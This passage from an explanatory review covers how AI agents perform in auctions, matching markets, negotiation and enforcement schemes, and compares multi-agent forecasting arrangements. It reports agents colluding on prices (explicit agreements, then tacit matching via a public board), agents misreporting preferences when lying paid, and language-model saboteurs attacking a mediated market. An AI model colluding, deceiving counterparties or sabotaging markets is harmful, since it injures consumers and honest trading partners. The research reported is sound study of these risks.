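| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 15.6% | $1.82 | 36%, 67% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 27.6% | 11.7% | $2.13 | 79%, 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 28.1% | $2.24 | 58%, 83% |
| People (Smith, 1962) | 11.8% | 3.5% | $2.03 | not given |

GPT-5.4 mini was the only model whose prices converged fairly steadily, as human traders' prices did. In the last round, its prices were still about three times as dispersed as theirs. The human prices come from a single session, and the comparison includes no figure for how much of the possible gain those traders achieved.

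The agents mostly failed because they haggled for too long. They usually improved on the best offer by only one cent. GPT-5.4 agents would rarely trade until the gap between the best bid and the best ask had almost closed, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro agents accepted gaps of about 50 cents on average. At one cent a turn, closing a gap of a dollar takes 100 turns, a third of the round, so GPT-5.4 markets averaged only 2.2 to 3.8 trades a round. The agents knew that orders were capped but apparently didn't know the limit, so they may not have realised that time was running out. Struski and colleagues acknowledge that more turns would probably have led to more trades. They also caution that the experiment was not designed to show whether smaller models trade better.

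*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested a different auction, one without haggling. Three buyers and three sellers each submitted one price at the same time. The auction paired the highest bid with the lowest ask, the second-highest with the second-lowest, and so on. A pair traded at the midpoint of its two prices if the bid was at least as high as the ask. In one condition, the agents also knew how the buyers ranked by value and the sellers by cost. In another, they knew everyone's exact values and costs.

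| Model | Share of possible gains, rankings only | Share of possible gains, exact figures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |

More information made the results worse because the agents used it to demand better prices. Suppose a buyer values an item at 90 and the seller's cost is 40. If both know this, the seller may ask 80 and the buyer may bid 50, so the trade fails and they lose a joint gain of 50. The midpoint rule encourages such demands, because a seller that raises its ask by 10 earns 5 more if the trade still goes ahead. Even when the agents had exact figures, the auction nearly always paired the right buyers and sellers, but the prices they submitted stopped them from trading.

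These results come from markets where every agent ran on the same model, but Erdogan and colleagues also paired models from different developers, testing all six combinations of GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Grok 4.3. Exact figures lowered the auction score in every pairing, by 4.9 to 14.6 percentage points. This is better evidence about independently built agents than most market experiments provide, though the markets were very small and lasted one round each.

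Disclosure sometimes works better than secrecy. When two agents negotiated exchanges of ten kinds of goods, disclosing exact figures raised the gains for nine of the ten models tested, and GPT-5.1's share of the possible gains rose from 63.8% to 80.4%. With so many possible exchanges, the agents needed the figures to find a good one. In a related test, a mediator did almost perfectly when Erdogan and colleagues gave it the exact figures and it proposed the exchange with the largest total gain. In a real market, the mediator would have to get the figures from the agents, who might misreport them, a problem the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule is meant to solve.

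### Prices that nobody changes

Hayek's argument requires someone to change the price when conditions change. In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) simulated a tourist district in Pokhara, Nepal, with 100 agents. The agents worked and shopped, and those that owned businesses could set prices and wages. Nearly all runs lasted two simulated weeks. Most used a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters and some used gpt-oss-20b, but no run mixed the two.

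When tourists arrived 12 times as often, business revenue was 4.62 times as high, but total wages hardly differed, so the workers' share of revenue fell from 90% to 20%. Business owners changed only about 0.3% of the 3,981 menu prices, however many tourists came, and used the price-setting tool about 18 times in a run of some 28,000 actions. Twenty agents who received a gift of 5,000 rupees still had 96.7% of it about 13 days later, whereas people typically spend between a fifth and half of a windfall.

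The agents may have left prices unchanged only because every business started with a complete menu and nothing prompted the owners to review it. Stronger models might also behave differently, since replacing the Qwen model changed every outcome that Regmi and colleagues measured. But other agents can't learn about scarcity from a price that nobody updates. A fixed rule that raises the price of a shared machine as its queue grows would not rely on an agent remembering to change the price.

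### Matching without payments

Users may not want money to decide who gets what, for example when patients need appointments. A matching procedure can instead use each side's rankings. The best-known is deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. Suppose coding agents need reviewers, and each reviewer can take one agent. Every coding agent first applies to the reviewer it ranks highest. Each reviewer provisionally keeps the applicant it ranks highest and rejects the rest, which then apply to their next choice. A reviewer may drop an earlier applicant for one it ranks higher, and the process ends when there are no new applications.

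If everyone reports their preferences honestly, the resulting match is stable, meaning that no coding agent and reviewer would both prefer each other to their assigned partners. Participants who apply can never do better by misreporting their preferences, but those who choose among applicants sometimes can.

*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) compared such procedures with free negotiation. Five applicants had to find partners among five companies, schools or nurseries, and all the agents knew each other's preferences. The agents in each experiment all used the same model, either GPT-5.2 or Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one form of negotiation, the organiser paired agents at random in each of up to 30 rounds. In the other, applicants chose whom to contact.

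Deferred acceptance produced a stable result in at least 86% of trials in every setting, while negotiation between random pairs never exceeded 60%. When applicants could choose whom to contact, the rate was below 70% in most settings but 99% or 100% in three. The simplest procedure, in which applicants took turns in a random order and each received its favourite of the remaining places, was the most efficient, judged by the applicants' preferences alone. Its result was efficient in at least 99% of trials, compared with at most 46% for negotiation between random pairs.

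The agents were also more honest than people under deferred acceptance. In the two markets that allowed a direct comparison, about 95% of agents reported their true rankings, compared with about 55% of people. When a procedure rewarded lying, many agents lied and often got a better place as a result. Some agents lied even when it could not help them. Under top trading cycles, a strategyproof but more complicated procedure in which applicants in effect swap their priorities, Gemini's honesty rate was mostly between 70% and 90%.

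Some agents named the procedure in their reasoning although the prompt had not, so they may have been recalling textbook advice to tell the truth. If so, agents might be less honest under an unfamiliar procedure with the same guarantee. Hoshino and colleagues suggest that designers could make use of such recall by publishing explanations of how their mechanisms work.

### Collusion on prices

Competition cannot keep prices down if sellers act together. In August 2026, Anthropic ran a pricing game with three to eight agents, each of which paid the same wholesale price of 10 and was told to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by round 3. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, they matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board.

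In theory, sellers who compete only on price in a single round will undercut each other until the price is close to 10. Over repeated rounds, keeping the price high can be more profitable. Suppose *n* sellers do this and share a total profit of G each round. A seller that slightly undercuts the others takes nearly all of G once, but earns nothing afterwards if they respond with a price war. If there is always a probability δ of another round, continuing to collude is worth G/(*n*(1 − δ)). This is more than G when δ is above 1 − 1/*n*, or about 67% for three sellers and 87.5% for eight. Sellers can collude this way without an agreement if each sees the others' prices and expects them to retaliate.

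Competing sellers with the same costs would also end up charging the same price, so matching prices don't prove collusion. How far the price stays above cost is better evidence, but it can also mislead. Struski and colleagues note that other researchers have treated high prices and one-cent undercutting as signs that AI agents are colluding. But in Struski and colleagues' own auctions, prices often stayed above the predicted level and agents constantly moved by one cent, apparently because the agents were poor at closing a deal. An investigator would therefore need to know how the same agents behave when they cannot collude.

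*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) describes experiments in which agents with competing goals divided a market among themselves. It cites work by Syrnikov and colleagues in which strictly enforced rules were needed to curb collusion. This is some support for monitoring and fining sellers, but the markets in such studies often had only two agents and a fixed way of interacting.

Anthropic's agents were all Claude models, and Anthropic argues that similar agents fall into collusion easily because they tend to make the same choice. Sellers from different developers might find it harder to settle on a price without talking, just as agents from different developers found it harder to agree on a signal in Cat and Dog. But sellers can match a price on a public board without a shared convention, because its meaning is obvious.

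Banning messages between sellers is therefore not enough to prevent collusion when they can see each other's prices. A marketplace could show each offer only to the customer who asked for it, which would let a seller cut its price without rivals noticing and retaliating. But honest sellers would also lose the information that prices are supposed to carry, and a seller could get around the restriction by sending an agent that poses as a customer.

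## Negotiation and binding agreements

Two agents that meet outside an organised market have to settle the terms themselves. They may miss a mutually beneficial deal because each hides what the deal is worth to it, because they follow incompatible rules about which offers to accept, or because neither can trust the other to honour the agreement. Better enforcement solves only the problem of trust.

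### Deals lost to private information

Suppose one company's agent wants to buy a data set from another's. The data set is worth *v* to the buyer, and the seller would rather keep it than accept less than *c*. Both values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and each agent knows only its own value. The buyer submits one bid and the seller submits one ask under the midpoint rule from Erdogan and colleagues' auctions.

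Honesty is not an equilibrium here. If the seller always asked for exactly *c*, a buyer with a value of 0.7 would gain about 0.12 on average by bidding 0.7 and about 0.16 by bidding 0.47. It would lose some deals but pay less for the rest. The seller has a similar reason to ask for too much. In 1983 the economists Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson found an equilibrium in which both follow simple formulas:

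bid = ⅔*v* + 1/12

ask = ⅔*c* + 1/4

The bid reaches the ask only if *v* exceeds *c* by at least 1/4. With *v* at 0.7 and *c* at 0.5, the buyer bids 0.55 and the seller asks 0.583, so they miss a deal that would have gained them 0.2 in total.

A gap of size *d* between *v* and *c* has a probability density of 1 − *d*. If the agents made every worthwhile deal, their average gain would be the integral of *d*(1 − *d*) from 0 to 1, which is 1/6. Because they trade only when the gap is at least 1/4, the integral starts at 1/4 instead, and their average gain is 9/64, or about 84% of the maximum. A deal is worthwhile 50% of the time and the agents trade only 28% of the time, but they lose only about 16% of the possible gain because the deals they miss are the least valuable ones.

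Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the same year that no procedure avoids such losses. Their theorem concerns one buyer, one seller and one item. The two values are independent and private, every value within each agent's range is possible, the ranges overlap, and both agents care only about their average profit. No procedure can then meet all of these conditions:

- The agents trade whenever the buyer's value is higher than the seller's, and never when it is lower.
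- Neither agent expects to gain by misreporting its value if the other is honest.
- Each agent, knowing its own value, expects to do at least as well by taking part as by staying out.
- No outsider adds money.

The theorem also covers open-ended haggling, because a program could ask both agents for their values and then haggle on their behalf exactly as they would have. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no procedure that meets the last three conditions captures more than 84% of the gains in the example above.

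An outsider could restore the missing deals by subsidizing them. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, the buyer would pay the seller's value, *c*, and the seller would receive the buyer's value, *v*, so neither would gain by lying. The outsider would have to cover the difference, which equals the whole gain from trade. A subsidy is unnecessary if the agents already know that a deal is worthwhile. If the buyer's value were always above 0.6 and the seller's always below 0.4, both would always accept a fixed price of 0.5. Agents that are honest by habit could also exceed the theorem's limit, though each developer could then profit by making its own agent less honest.

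Even in the original example, a fixed price of 0.5 captures 75% of the possible gains and gives neither agent a reason to lie. A fixed price may suit agents that would not find the formulas on their own, but they have to agree on what it is. If the buyer's developer assumes that 0.4 is the only reasonable price and the seller's developer assumes 0.6, the buyer never bids above 0.4 and the seller never asks for less than 0.6, so the two never trade. Each agent would still capture 72% of the possible gains when paired with a copy of itself.

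### Incompatible bargaining rules

In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* (2021), Torges argued that mismatches like this could be disastrous between very powerful AI systems, even if each system did what its developer wanted. Both governments in the Cuban missile crisis would have considered nuclear war a catastrophe, yet they came close to fighting one. Torges thinks more intelligent leaders might not have reduced the danger, because intelligence alone doesn't determine which of several acceptable agreements to choose.

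Suppose agents for companies A and B can adopt plan X, worth 8 to A and 3 to B, or plan Y, worth 5 to each. Without an agreement, both companies get nothing. A's agent accepts only the plan with the largest total, which is X. B's agent accepts only the most equal plan, which is Y. Both rules are defensible, but together they prevent a deal. B's agent may refuse X, although 3 is better than nothing, because an agent known to accept anything will receive very poor offers. Its developer may have committed it to rejecting unfair terms, or it may have learned to do so in training.

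Agents may also start with different beliefs about each other. One may make a threat it considers credible while the other takes it for a bluff. These beliefs could depend on chance events in training, such as which opponents an agent met.

Torges expects independent development to make these clashes more likely, and compares AI systems developed independently to people who grow up in different cultures. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to split a sum, and both get nothing if the other refuses. Western university students usually offered 42% to 48% on average, while average offers across fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25% to 57%. People from different cultures also tend to cooperate less with each other, but Torges considers this weak evidence because distrust of strangers could explain it.

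More capable agents could try to agree on a method for choosing between their rules. But any method would favour one side, so they might dispute the method too. Torges therefore thinks developers should agree on compatible rules beforehand, while they are still unsure which rule would benefit them. They could train their systems in the same negotiating environments, give them common instructions, or build a single system together. An agreement on compatible rules would need little enforcement, because a developer that abandoned it would also harm itself.

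The argument shows that agreement is not guaranteed, but not that it is unlikely. Agents sometimes settle on a procedure, as the copies of Mythos 5 did when they agreed on a performance contest, although those agents shared a model. B's agent could also take a middle course between accepting every offer and rejecting every unfair one, by accepting X slightly less than five-eighths of the time. A's agent would then expect less than 5 from insisting on X, and would do better by accepting Y. If A's agent insisted anyway, the deal would still fail about 37.5% of the time, so a cautious design reduces the problem Torges describes without removing it.

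Developers might not do better than their agents. In Torges's simple model, two developers coordinate reliably if one visibly commits first. If they choose at the same time, or keep releasing new versions, each may hold out for the rule it prefers. A company whose agents mostly sell already knows it would prefer a rule that favours sellers. Competitors that agree on how their agents bargain may also breach competition law, a question Torges leaves open. His argument matters most when a failed negotiation is very damaging and neither side can deal with anyone else. It matters less when an agent fails to buy a data set, because the agent can usually approach another seller.

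### Ways to make a promise binding

Agents that agree on terms may still gain by breaking them. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a prisoner's dilemma in which two agents get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and its partner gets 0. An agent therefore earns 1 point more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever its partner does.

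When players meet repeatedly, defecting now can lower a player's later payoffs. Suppose there is an 80% chance of another round after each one, so the players meet five times on average. If they always cooperate, each expects 5 × 2 = 10 points. A player that defects in the first round gets 3 points, but if its partner never cooperates again, it can expect 1 point in each remaining round. There are four of these on average, so its expected total is 7. Cooperation can be an equilibrium as long as the chance of another round is at least 50%. It tends to break down if the players know which round is the last.

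Agents that rarely meet twice need a reputation system, which shows each agent's record to its future partners. The record has to distinguish an agent that cheated from one that refused to cooperate with a cheat. Otherwise, punishing a cheat damages the punisher's own reputation, so each agent would rather leave the punishment to others.

A mediator can remove the temptation to defect within a single round. Each player may delegate its decision to the mediator, which follows a public rule. If both players delegate, the mediator cooperates for both, and if only one does, it defects for that player. Delegating is therefore never worse than defecting. If the partner delegates, delegating earns 2 and defecting earns 1. If the partner does not delegate, the mediator defects, so delegating and defecting earn the same.

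A contract changes the payoffs. Suppose both players sign one that requires a lone defector to give its partner 2 points. Defecting against a cooperator then earns 3 − 2 = 1, compared with 2 for cooperating, and the partner of a lone defector gets 2 instead of 0. Cooperating is now better whatever the partner does. Any penalty above 1 point would work if someone can collect it.

Programs that can read each other may not need a third party. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both owners submit it, neither can gain by submitting something else. But a single extra space in one program would make both defect, so the method is useless for independently built agents. Caspar Oesterheld later proposed a program that cooperates outright with a small probability, such as 5%,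 and otherwise simulates how the other program would respond to it and copies that response. Two such programs always cooperate, even if different people wrote them and the code differs, because the chain of simulations eventually reaches one that cooperates outright. With a probability of 5%, Oesterheld's program defects 95% of the time against a program that always defects.

Language models are poorly suited to agreements that rely on agents reading each other's programs. Developers usually keep their models' weights secret, and reading billions of them would not reveal what an agent will do. Each agent would also need proof that the program it read is the one the other is running. The agents could instead leave the decision to a short program that both can read and that holds their deposits. Tewolde and colleagues suggest programs that read each other as a subject for future research.

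### Experiments with enforcement

Tewolde and colleagues compared repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts using five models from four developers: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-30B. Gemini played both with and without reasoning, making six kinds of agent. The researchers told each agent to maximise its own points and tested every combination of agents three times. The agents played the prisoner's dilemma, a trust game, a three-player game about contributing to a common fund, and the traveller's dilemma, in which the player that names the lower price gets a bonus.

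In the mediation and contract tests, each agent proposed a mediator's rule or a contract, and the group chose one by approval voting. In the repeated games, agents could see the last three rounds, and there was an 80% chance of another round. The table gives average scores over the four games, from 0 (everyone defected) to 1 (everyone cooperated).

| Mechanism | Equal mix of agents | After better-scoring agents spread |
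|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 0.32 | not tested |
| Reputation, including earlier partners' records | 0.23 | not tested |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switch to the agents that score best. No model learned during the simulation, so much of the improvement came from weaker agents disappearing. In one common-fund game with contracts, GPT-4o, Qwen and the reasoning version of Gemini died out. The near-perfect scores therefore come from a less varied population than real users' agents would meet at first.

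Tewolde and colleagues prove that if every player prefers some outcome to an equilibrium of the original game, mediation and contracts can make that outcome an equilibrium. Repetition and the fuller version of reputation can do the same if another round is likely enough. But mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, so the agents still have to coordinate on the better equilibrium.

Reputation failed, apparently because the models had trouble using the records. Agents cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record. They also did better when further rounds were less likely, even though a good reputation is worth less then. The trouble with using records may also explain why more detail made the results worse.

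Mediation depended on agents recognising a good offer. GPT-4o scored only 0.24, and both it and Qwen often failed to delegate. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that delegating was best but still chose partly at random to "stay unpredictable". Contracts were easier to follow, but agents did not gain equally from them. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated. Claude averaged 0.56 and was sometimes too generous, though its results varied widely between games.

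Contracts ranked much lower in a marketplace study from July 2026, *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026). The study simulated 18 traders, all running on DeepSeek-V3 and instructed to pursue only their own interests. Each trader could make one of three goods. Making a unit reduced its payoff by 1, and consuming a unit of either of the other two goods raised it by 3. The traders bartered with seven to nine neighbours and could take a partner's goods without delivering their own. During the 200 rounds, Ng and Shen added saboteurs that always cheated: four after round 50, four more after round 100 and eight more after round 150.

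All the traders could send messages. Ng and Shen tested messages alone and then messages combined with each of seven mechanisms. The next table shows the average gain of an honest trader.

| Mechanism | Rounds 1–50, no saboteurs | Rounds 151–200, 16 saboteurs | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Freedom to drop and replace neighbours | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Automatic regulator that fines and suspends | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
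| Messages alone | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts with a penalty of 6 for breach | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Complaints to an adjudicator, for a fee | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Paying to punish other traders | 189 | 160 | 685 |

Traders did fairly well with messages alone, probably because they kept meeting the same neighbours and remembered who had cheated them. The experiment therefore tested what a formal mechanism adds when traders already deal with each other repeatedly. Public reputation scores did not help, possibly because traders already knew the records of the partners they used most.

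Contracts did badly because the traders needed a new one for every trade, whereas in CoopEval a single contract covered the whole game. The traders rejected or ignored about 30% of the 4,817 contracts proposed, and broke 21% of those that fell due. They completed 2,717 trades with contracts, compared with 12,563 with messages alone. A standing agreement that covered many trades might have done better. With mediation, a trader only had to delegate a trade, and neither side could cheat if both delegated.

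Ng and Shen also replaced the simple saboteurs with language-model agents and tried six sets of instructions for attacking the mediated market. In the most damaging attack, the saboteurs sent hundreds of proposals as bait. They also mentioned real trades and invented selfish motives for them, which honest traders could not check. The honest traders' average gain fell from 1,556 to 1,350, but the market did not collapse. In the run with a cruder attack, the average rose to 1,773. Each condition ran only once, and this rise was larger than the fall in the most damaging attack, so the gap between the results with contracts and those with messages alone may well be due to chance. The mediator was part of the simulation's software, so it could not steal, take sides or go out of business.

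### Sharing how a choice would change

Agents can also coordinate better by explaining what would change their plans. *Ripple Effect Protocol* (Chopra, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) adds such statements to ordinary messages. An agent that orders 120 units might say it would order 15 more if demand rose by 10%, and 5 fewer if its supplier's capacity improved. The protocol combines the neighbours' statements into shared figures, such as a target stock level, and each agent consults them before its next decision. If the whole group must agree on something, the protocol takes the median of the agents' figures.

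Chopra and colleagues compared the protocol with free-text messages in which agents told each other their decisions and reasons. All the agents ran on Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024. In a simulated supply chain, customer demand doubled in round 4. With free-text messages, the companies ordered too much and then too little for more than ten rounds, at a total cost of $7,300. With the protocol, orders settled within three or four rounds and the cost was $4,251. When 20 agents had to agree on the time and price of a trip to the cinema, 70–75% reached agreement with the protocol and at most 35% did without it.

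The baseline had neither the shared figures nor the statements, so the comparison does not show which of them helped. The method of combining the statements mattered less. When a numerical formula combined them instead of a language model, the supply chain's cost was $4,680, still far below $7,300.

The protocol also delayed overfishing among 12 simulated fishing companies. The fish stock stayed above a critical level for two seasons longer than with ordinary messages, but it still declined. A company could say that it would limit its fleet if the others did the same, but this was not binding. Chopra and colleagues assume that agents are cooperative and honest. In a negotiation over price, an agent that truthfully revealed the worst price it would accept would lose most of its gain, so it would have the same reason to mislead as the buyer and seller in Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem.

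### Enforcement between organisations

In a simulation, the software identifies cheating and collects the penalty, but when the agents belong to different companies, someone has to do this work. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) sets out what organisations should arrange before their agents deal with each other. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, prepared the report for Australia's industry department, but the report does not commit the government to any policy.

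The parties need to know what they agreed to. In one of the report's examples, a buyer's agent orders a quantity of 18 for delivery on 03-07-2026. The buyer means 18 bags of coffee on 7 March, but the supplier prepares 18 crates for 3 July. A message standard can require both fields without defining what they mean, so Reid and colleagues recommend that the agreement define such terms. They also suggest that both agents restate the terms before committing.

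Each agent also needs an identity that can be traced to an organisation. Without one, an agent with a bad record can return under a new name. The results of Tewolde and colleagues suggest that this could benefit the agent considerably, because their models treated partners with no record better than partners that had just cooperated.

To prove a breach, the parties need compatible records. Reid and colleagues propose that each organisation sign a log of its own agents' actions and add it to a shared log that reveals any later changes. Signing commits the organisation to the entry but doesn't prove that the entry is true. If the records often fail to settle disputes, the penalty has to be larger. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a player gains 1 point by cheating, so a penalty of 2 deters cheating only if the injured party can prove the breach more than half the time. If it can prove only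 a quarter of breaches, the penalty has to exceed 4.

An AI agent cannot pay a fine with its own money or go to prison, so a person or an organisation must be liable for what it does. Reid and colleagues list liability among the matters a shared agreement should settle. The company that deploys an agent is the obvious party to pay, since it chose the agent and set its limits. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Liability is harder to assign when a fault in the underlying model or an attack through another company's agent caused the breach.

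Even when it is clear who made a deal, the agent may have lacked the authority to make it. In another of the report's examples, a company allows its agent to spend $20,000, realizes during the negotiation that this limit was a mistake, and lowers it to $10,000. The agent, which checked its limit only at the start, agrees to a price above $10,000. The seller has done nothing wrong and may already have shipped the goods. The agent should have checked its limit again before committing. A cooling-off period would also give the buyer time to cancel, but it would make every honest seller wait.

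People have to settle disputes that the agents cannot resolve themselves or by checking their records. Reid and colleagues recommend naming arbitrators and standards of evidence in advance, and requiring human approval for expensive or irreversible deals. Arbitration takes much longer than the deals, so it suits a few large disputes better than thousands of small ones, and it helps only users who realise something has gone wrong.

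Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) suggests that users may not notice a bad deal. Claude agents negotiated sales of real belongings for 69 employees, who had agreed to honour the results and could not intervene. In the market whose deals were honoured, all the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Anthropic also ran three copies of the market for comparison. In two of them, each employee had an even chance of being represented by the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. The employees did not know which model they had.

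Employees represented by Opus completed about two more deals each than those represented by Haiku. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price in the market was $12. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect. Yet employees rated the two models' deals almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 was perfectly fair. Of the 28 employees who had each model once in the mixed markets, 11 preferred the results they got with Haiku.

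The participants were colleagues who had volunteered, and all the agents came from one developer, so the size of the gap may not carry over to other markets. No one in the experiment broke an agreement, and an appeals procedure would have corrected nothing, because a weak negotiator's deals can be valid and honestly made but still worse than its user could have had. Anthropic detected the difference only by running the same market several times with different models, which a single customer cannot do.

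## Experiments that compare mechanisms directly

Contracts did best of the four mechanisms in *CoopEval*, but in Ng and Shen's simulated market they did slightly worse than messages alone. The two studies used different games, models and rules, so comparing their results doesn't show which mechanism is better. A direct comparison requires an experiment in which the same agents face the same problem under each mechanism. Even then, the results can mislead if one mechanism gives agents more information, messages or computation than another.

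### More information or better coordination

Suppose an agent that searches the web once answers 70% of a set of questions correctly, while three agents that each search once and then vote get 80%. The vote may have helped, but the team also had three searches and could do three times as much reasoning. To find out what the vote contributed, the experimenter has to give the single agent three searches and as much reasoning as the whole team.

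Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026) formalize this problem in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*. They compare a team with one ideal decision maker that sees everything the team's members see. The decision maker can always do at least as well as the team, because it could work out what each member would have written to the others and then give the team's answer. If two arrangements differ in their tools, retrieved documents or message length, one may do better only because it has more information, so Ao and colleagues conclude that comparing them cannot show whether coordination helped.

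In their own tests, GPT-4.1 mini answered 90.7% of 200 multiple-choice questions correctly on its own, 41.2% in a relay of two agents and 22.5% in a relay of five. Random guessing among the four options would score 25%. A relay of three scored 43.5% in its basic form and 75.2% when the agents passed on probabilities, so the form of the messages caused much of the loss. Extra information also had a large effect. On questions about an invented body of knowledge, a single agent scored 24.3% without a look-up tool and 82.7% with one. Comparing a team that has the tool with a single agent that doesn't would therefore make the team look much better, even if its members worked together badly.

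The theory only partly fits independently built agents. The ideal decision maker has every agent's facts, which competing companies may refuse to share. In the model, everyone also wants the same result. Ao and colleagues note that their fuller analysis, which covers how best to pass on evidence that all the agents share, does not apply to agents with different private information.

Several agents with their own aims can serve a user better than one, even with equal resources. *ALIGN* (2026) proves that, for the same total number of candidate answers, some arrangement with several agents serves the user at least as well as any arrangement with one. Suppose each candidate answer is worth a random amount between 0 and 1 to the user, unrelated to what the agents prefer. An agent that drafts two answers and submits its own favourite gives the user 1/2 on average. If two agents draft one answer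 each and the user picks the better one, the average is 2/3. However, the user must be able to tell which answer is better, and the theorem does not show that every team will do well.

### One model in five arrangements

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, designed an experiment to keep information constant. They used one model, Claude Opus 4.6, and 100 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. All the questions resolved after the model's training data ended. Every agent could look up a market's description and past prices, but none could search the web. Only the arrangement of the agents changed:

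- In the ensemble, three agents forecast separately and the system averaged their probabilities.
- In the debate, three agents read each other's forecasts and revised their own over two rounds.
- In the orchestrator arrangement, a planner gave parts of the question to three specialists and combined their answers.
- In the pipeline, a researcher, an analyst and a forecaster worked in turn, each building on the work before.
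- In the consensus arrangement, three agents revised their forecasts until they were within five percentage points of each other or had finished three rounds.

The agents forecast how questions on a market would resolve but did not trade with one another, so the study did not test an information market as a way of pooling what agents know.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where an event that happens counts as 1 and one that does not counts as 0. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, and a forecaster that always answers 50% scores 0.25. Like the logarithmic scoring rule, the Brier score is proper, meaning it rewards honest forecasts.

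Two forecasters can have the same Brier score for different reasons. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split the score into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − discrimination

To calculate the parts, one sorts the *N* forecasts into groups with similar probabilities. Let group *k* contain *n*ₖ forecasts with an average probability of *f*ₖ, let *o*ₖ be the share of its events that happened, and let *o* be the share that happened over all the questions. Then:

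uncertainty = *o*(1 − *o*)

calibration error = (1/*N*) Σ *n*ₖ(*f*ₖ − *o*ₖ)²

discrimination = (1/*N*) Σ *n*ₖ(*o*ₖ − *o*)²

Uncertainty depends only on the questions. Calibration error is low if events forecast at 80% happen about 80% of the time. Discrimination is high if the forecaster separates events that happen from events that don't.

Suppose a forecaster predicts 100 events, half of which happen. The forecaster gives 50 events an 80% chance, and 35 of them happen. The forecaster gives the other 50 a 20% chance, and 15 of them happen. Uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The forecasts are off by 0.1 in both groups, so the calibration error is 0.1² = 0.01. The groups' actual rates, 70% and 30%, each differ from the overall rate of 50% by 0.2, so discrimination is 0.2² = 0.04. The Brier score is 0.25 + 0.01 − 0.04 = 0.22.

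In the experiment, uncertainty was 0.249 for every arrangement because the questions were the same.

| Arrangement | Brier score | Calibration error | Discrimination | Tokens per question | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 0.153 | 0.013 | 0.109 | 55,253 | $0.36 |
| Ensemble | 0.159 | 0.020 | 0.110 | 15,362 | $0.10 |
| Orchestrator | 0.162 | 0.025 | 0.112 | 49,215 | $0.31 |
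| Debate | 0.170 | 0.020 | 0.100 | 36,015 | $0.23 |
| Consensus | 0.181 | 0.026 | 0.094 | 15,113 | $0.10 |

No arrangement beat the market price from a day before each question resolved, which scored 0.152. The agents could see this price and, without web search, had little information to add.

No difference between arrangements was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Comparing five arrangements in pairs takes ten tests, and if each had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 40%. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov therefore divided the usual p-value threshold of 0.05 by ten. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the arrangements were equally good.) The smallest p-value was 0.075, above even the usual threshold. A second method, which resampled the questions, suggested that consensus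 was worse than the pipeline, ensemble and orchestrator, but this result did not hold at a stricter level.

A few questions strongly affected the ranking. When the market put the actress Renate Reinsve's chance of an award nomination at 87%, the consensus agents lowered their forecast to 35% through discussion, while the other arrangements stayed between 83% and 87%. On a question about the price of oil, the consensus agents settled on 15% and the pipeline on 85%. Both events happened, and these two questions account for about 0.011 of the 0.028 gap between consensus and the pipeline. A football question reduced the gap by about 0.003, because the pipeline forecast 25% for an event that happened while the others stayed at 50%.

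Nechepurenko and Shuvalov had also predicted each arrangement's calibration and discrimination, and they count three of five predictions as correct, which is generous. They had expected consensus to have very low calibration error, but it had the highest of the five arrangements. The orchestrator, which they had also expected to be well calibrated, had the second-highest.

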